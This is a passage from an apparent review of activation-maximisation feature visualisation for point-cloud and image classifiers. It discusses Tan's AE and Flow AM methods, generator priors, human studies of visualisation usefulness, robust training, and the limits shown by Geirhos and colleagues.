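The Fourier transform of a cloud of 1,024 points $x_j$ is $f(k) = \sum_j e^{-i k \cdot x_j}$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit, and its magnitudes don't depend on the order of the points. But most choices of magnitude and phase don't correspond to any set of 1,024 points, so a penalty for departing from the target magnitudes would have to replace MACO's fixed magnitudes. A tight clump of 1,000 points gives magnitudes near 1,000 at all long wavelengths, whereas moving one point changes each $f(k)$ by at most 2. The penalty would therefore spread out the clump but do little to keep a single point from drifting far away, which would require a separate limit on the coordinates.

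*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies MACO to individual predictions by identifying the neurons that contributed to each one and maximising the sum of their activations. The same approach could build a shape from the features that led PointNet to classify some potted plants as vases.

### Generator networks and a test of the prior

Tan's AE closely follows the method that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) describe in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They used an existing generator that rebuilds photographs from the features of CaffeNet, an image classifier, and searched for the code that maximised the class score minus a small penalty on the code's length. They also limited every number in the code to a range based on real images, which substantially improved the pictures. Tan's search has no such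 limit.

The image generator builds its picture with convolutional layers that apply the same filters across the grid, and 3D-GAN's generator does this for voxels. Tan's decoder produces coordinates directly, so it needs no grid. A mesh decoder could move the vertices of a template, but this would leave the connections between them unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the pictures reflect the classifier or the generator. They kept the generator the same and trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. For the altered classes, the search produced pictures with cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, so these properties must have come from the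 classifiers.

This is better evidence of fidelity than Tan's dropout test, because the classifiers are intact and the correct result is known in advance. A 3D version could use PointNet trained on ordinary chairs and on chairs with their quarters rearranged. The first step should be to check whether AE's autoencoder can reconstruct the rearranged chairs.

The image generator produced its best pictures for CaffeNet and worse ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet, either because these networks differ from the one that supplied the generator's features or because gradients weaken in deeper networks. AE's results only partly fit the first explanation. Its encoder resembles PointNet, and its Chamfer distance (CD) was much worse on DGCNN than on PointNet, but slightly better on PointNet++.

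### Flow AM on photographs

In *Flow AM*, Tan also tried a point-cloud method on images. He trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, to 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and applied the method to classes including "airplane" and "automobile". The pictures were no better than those from plain AM.

Tan attributes this to where the activations differ. In PointNet, the activations for scattered point clouds and real objects differ mainly in the fully connected layers, which describe the whole shape. In ResNet18, the large differences are in the convolutional layers, whose filters have the same weights at every position but must respond to different local features. He considers activations from such layers unsuitable for matching.

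This explains why matching position by position should fail. If one airplane is on the left of its photograph and another is on the right, the average activation map has a faint airplane on each side. But there are other ways to match features. On CIFAR-10, *Dreaming to Distill* matched each feature's mean and variance, which don't depend on position. Fel and colleagues matched activations in the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer and obtained images with the same general content as the originals. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) looks for an image that makes the input to the last layer zero, to use as a neutral baseline for testing attributions. Tan's trial is therefore evidence only against his particular way of matching activations for images.

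### Whether visualisations help people

Tan measures perceptibility with formulas, whereas several image studies have tested what people learn from the visualisations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran two experiments with 10 and 23 participants. Each participant saw reference images for a feature map in Inception V1 (GoogLeNet) and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either optimised images or real photographs with extreme activations. With real photographs, participants were more accurate, more confident and, when correct, about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people.

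Real photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task because they resemble the photographs in the question. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked participants to predict the effect of an intervention. They covered different parts of the same photograph with a square, and participants chose the version that would activate the unit more strongly. If optimised images isolate the cause of an activation, they should be especially helpful here. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and showed each only one type of reference.

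| Task | Optimised images | Real photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| The same, with a single reference image | 65% | 73% | not applicable |
| Choose between two covered versions | 67% | 66% to 67% | 60% |

In the covering task, the optimised images raised people's accuracy by only about 7 percentage points over having no reference images, and real photographs raised it by about as much. Fel and colleagues repeated the task with 174 participants and used neurons from the output layer, so their study is the closest comparison to class-optimal shapes. MACO's images helped people significantly more than the Fourier method's, which were not significantly better than no images.

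A 3D version of the image experiment could show one group of participants class-optimal chairs, another the highest-scoring real chairs and a third no reference chairs, then ask all of them which of two damaged chairs PointNet would score higher. The third group would be essential because anyone can guess, without references, that removing the legs matters more than removing a few points from the seat. The user study in *XSPLAIN* asked people only about their preferences and confidence.

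### Robust classifiers

Researchers can also obtain more recognisable images by changing how they train the classifier. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst small change $\delta$ to each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the strength of a visible edge and by 0.01 in each of 1,000 faint pixels. An ordinary classifier can add up the faint differences, which total 10, and AM would then produce noise across those pixels. If an adversary can change every value by 0.02, the total can fall from 10 to −10, but the edge difference can fall only from 1 to 0.98. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the edge, and AM produces a visible edge instead of noise.

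Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe robust training as a prior on the features a network learns. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that visualising robust networks' features often gives recognisable patterns that recur across random starts. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, finds it surprising that a robust network's images for "dog", "bird" and "insect" resemble animals, because the network had learned only to tell animals apart. One can tell a zebra from a horse by its stripes without knowing what the rest of the zebra looks like.

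Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, using the task of choosing between two photographs. Optimised images helped people significantly more with a robust ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one, though real photographs helped far more with both. Larger networks and larger training sets brought no improvement. Pictures from a robust classifier also don't explain the ordinary network it replaces, because the two are different classifiers.

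*Beyond Pixels* is a partial 3D precedent. It optimised meshes through a robust ResNet-50, but it also used four geometric penalties, so its shapes don't show what robustness contributed. Tan's papers don't describe adversarial training for the classifiers they explain, so it remains an open question whether it would help with point clouds. Training against shifts of 0.05 per coordinate would probably not be enough, because a runaway point can end up 16 units away. The adversary would have to be able to move a few points long distances. PointNet with median pooling would be an easy first test, since moving one point almost never changed its prediction, even without adversarial training.

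### What the highest-scoring input can reveal

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that someone with control over a network can make its visualisations misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images stays essentially the same. They also prove that visualisations of unaltered networks carry no general guarantee. Suppose a user knows the inputs with the lowest and highest activation and both activation values, and wants to predict the activation $f(x)$ for some other input. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most

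$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

For any other rule, the largest error is at least this big for some function with exactly the same visualisations. A function that rises from 0 at one end of a line to 1 at the other can stay near 0 until just before the end, or jump to nearly 1 at the start. The extremes are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the values in between. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for linear functions with more than one input. It doesn't depend on the inputs being pixels, so knowing the class-optimal chair and its score guarantees nothing about PointNet's score for an ordinary stool.

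This is a worst case, and trained networks may be far more regular. The 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that people can learn something from optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend these images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of tissue classifiers, similarly treats class visualisations as specific to one model and dataset. To save computation, it generated them from only one of its five trained models. For 3D classifiers, repeating the search on several separately trained PointNets would show which parts of a chair recur.

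Geirhos and colleagues also measured whether a real network processes visualisations as it processes photographs. In every layer of Inception V1, they correlated the activations for a class visualisation with those for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the correlations so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. For example, if photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.8 and photographs of different classes 0.3, a visualisation with a correlation of 0.4 scores (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. The scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

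Tan's comparison of PointNet's layers is almost the same test. Plain AM's scattered clouds fail it in the alignment sub-networks, while AE's shapes pass there, even though the dropout test indicates that the outlines of AE's shapes come from the decoder. This agrees with the warning by Geirhos and colleagues that passing is necessary but not sufficient. Flow AM directly optimises the similarity that the test measures, so only layers left out of the matching could independently test its shapes.
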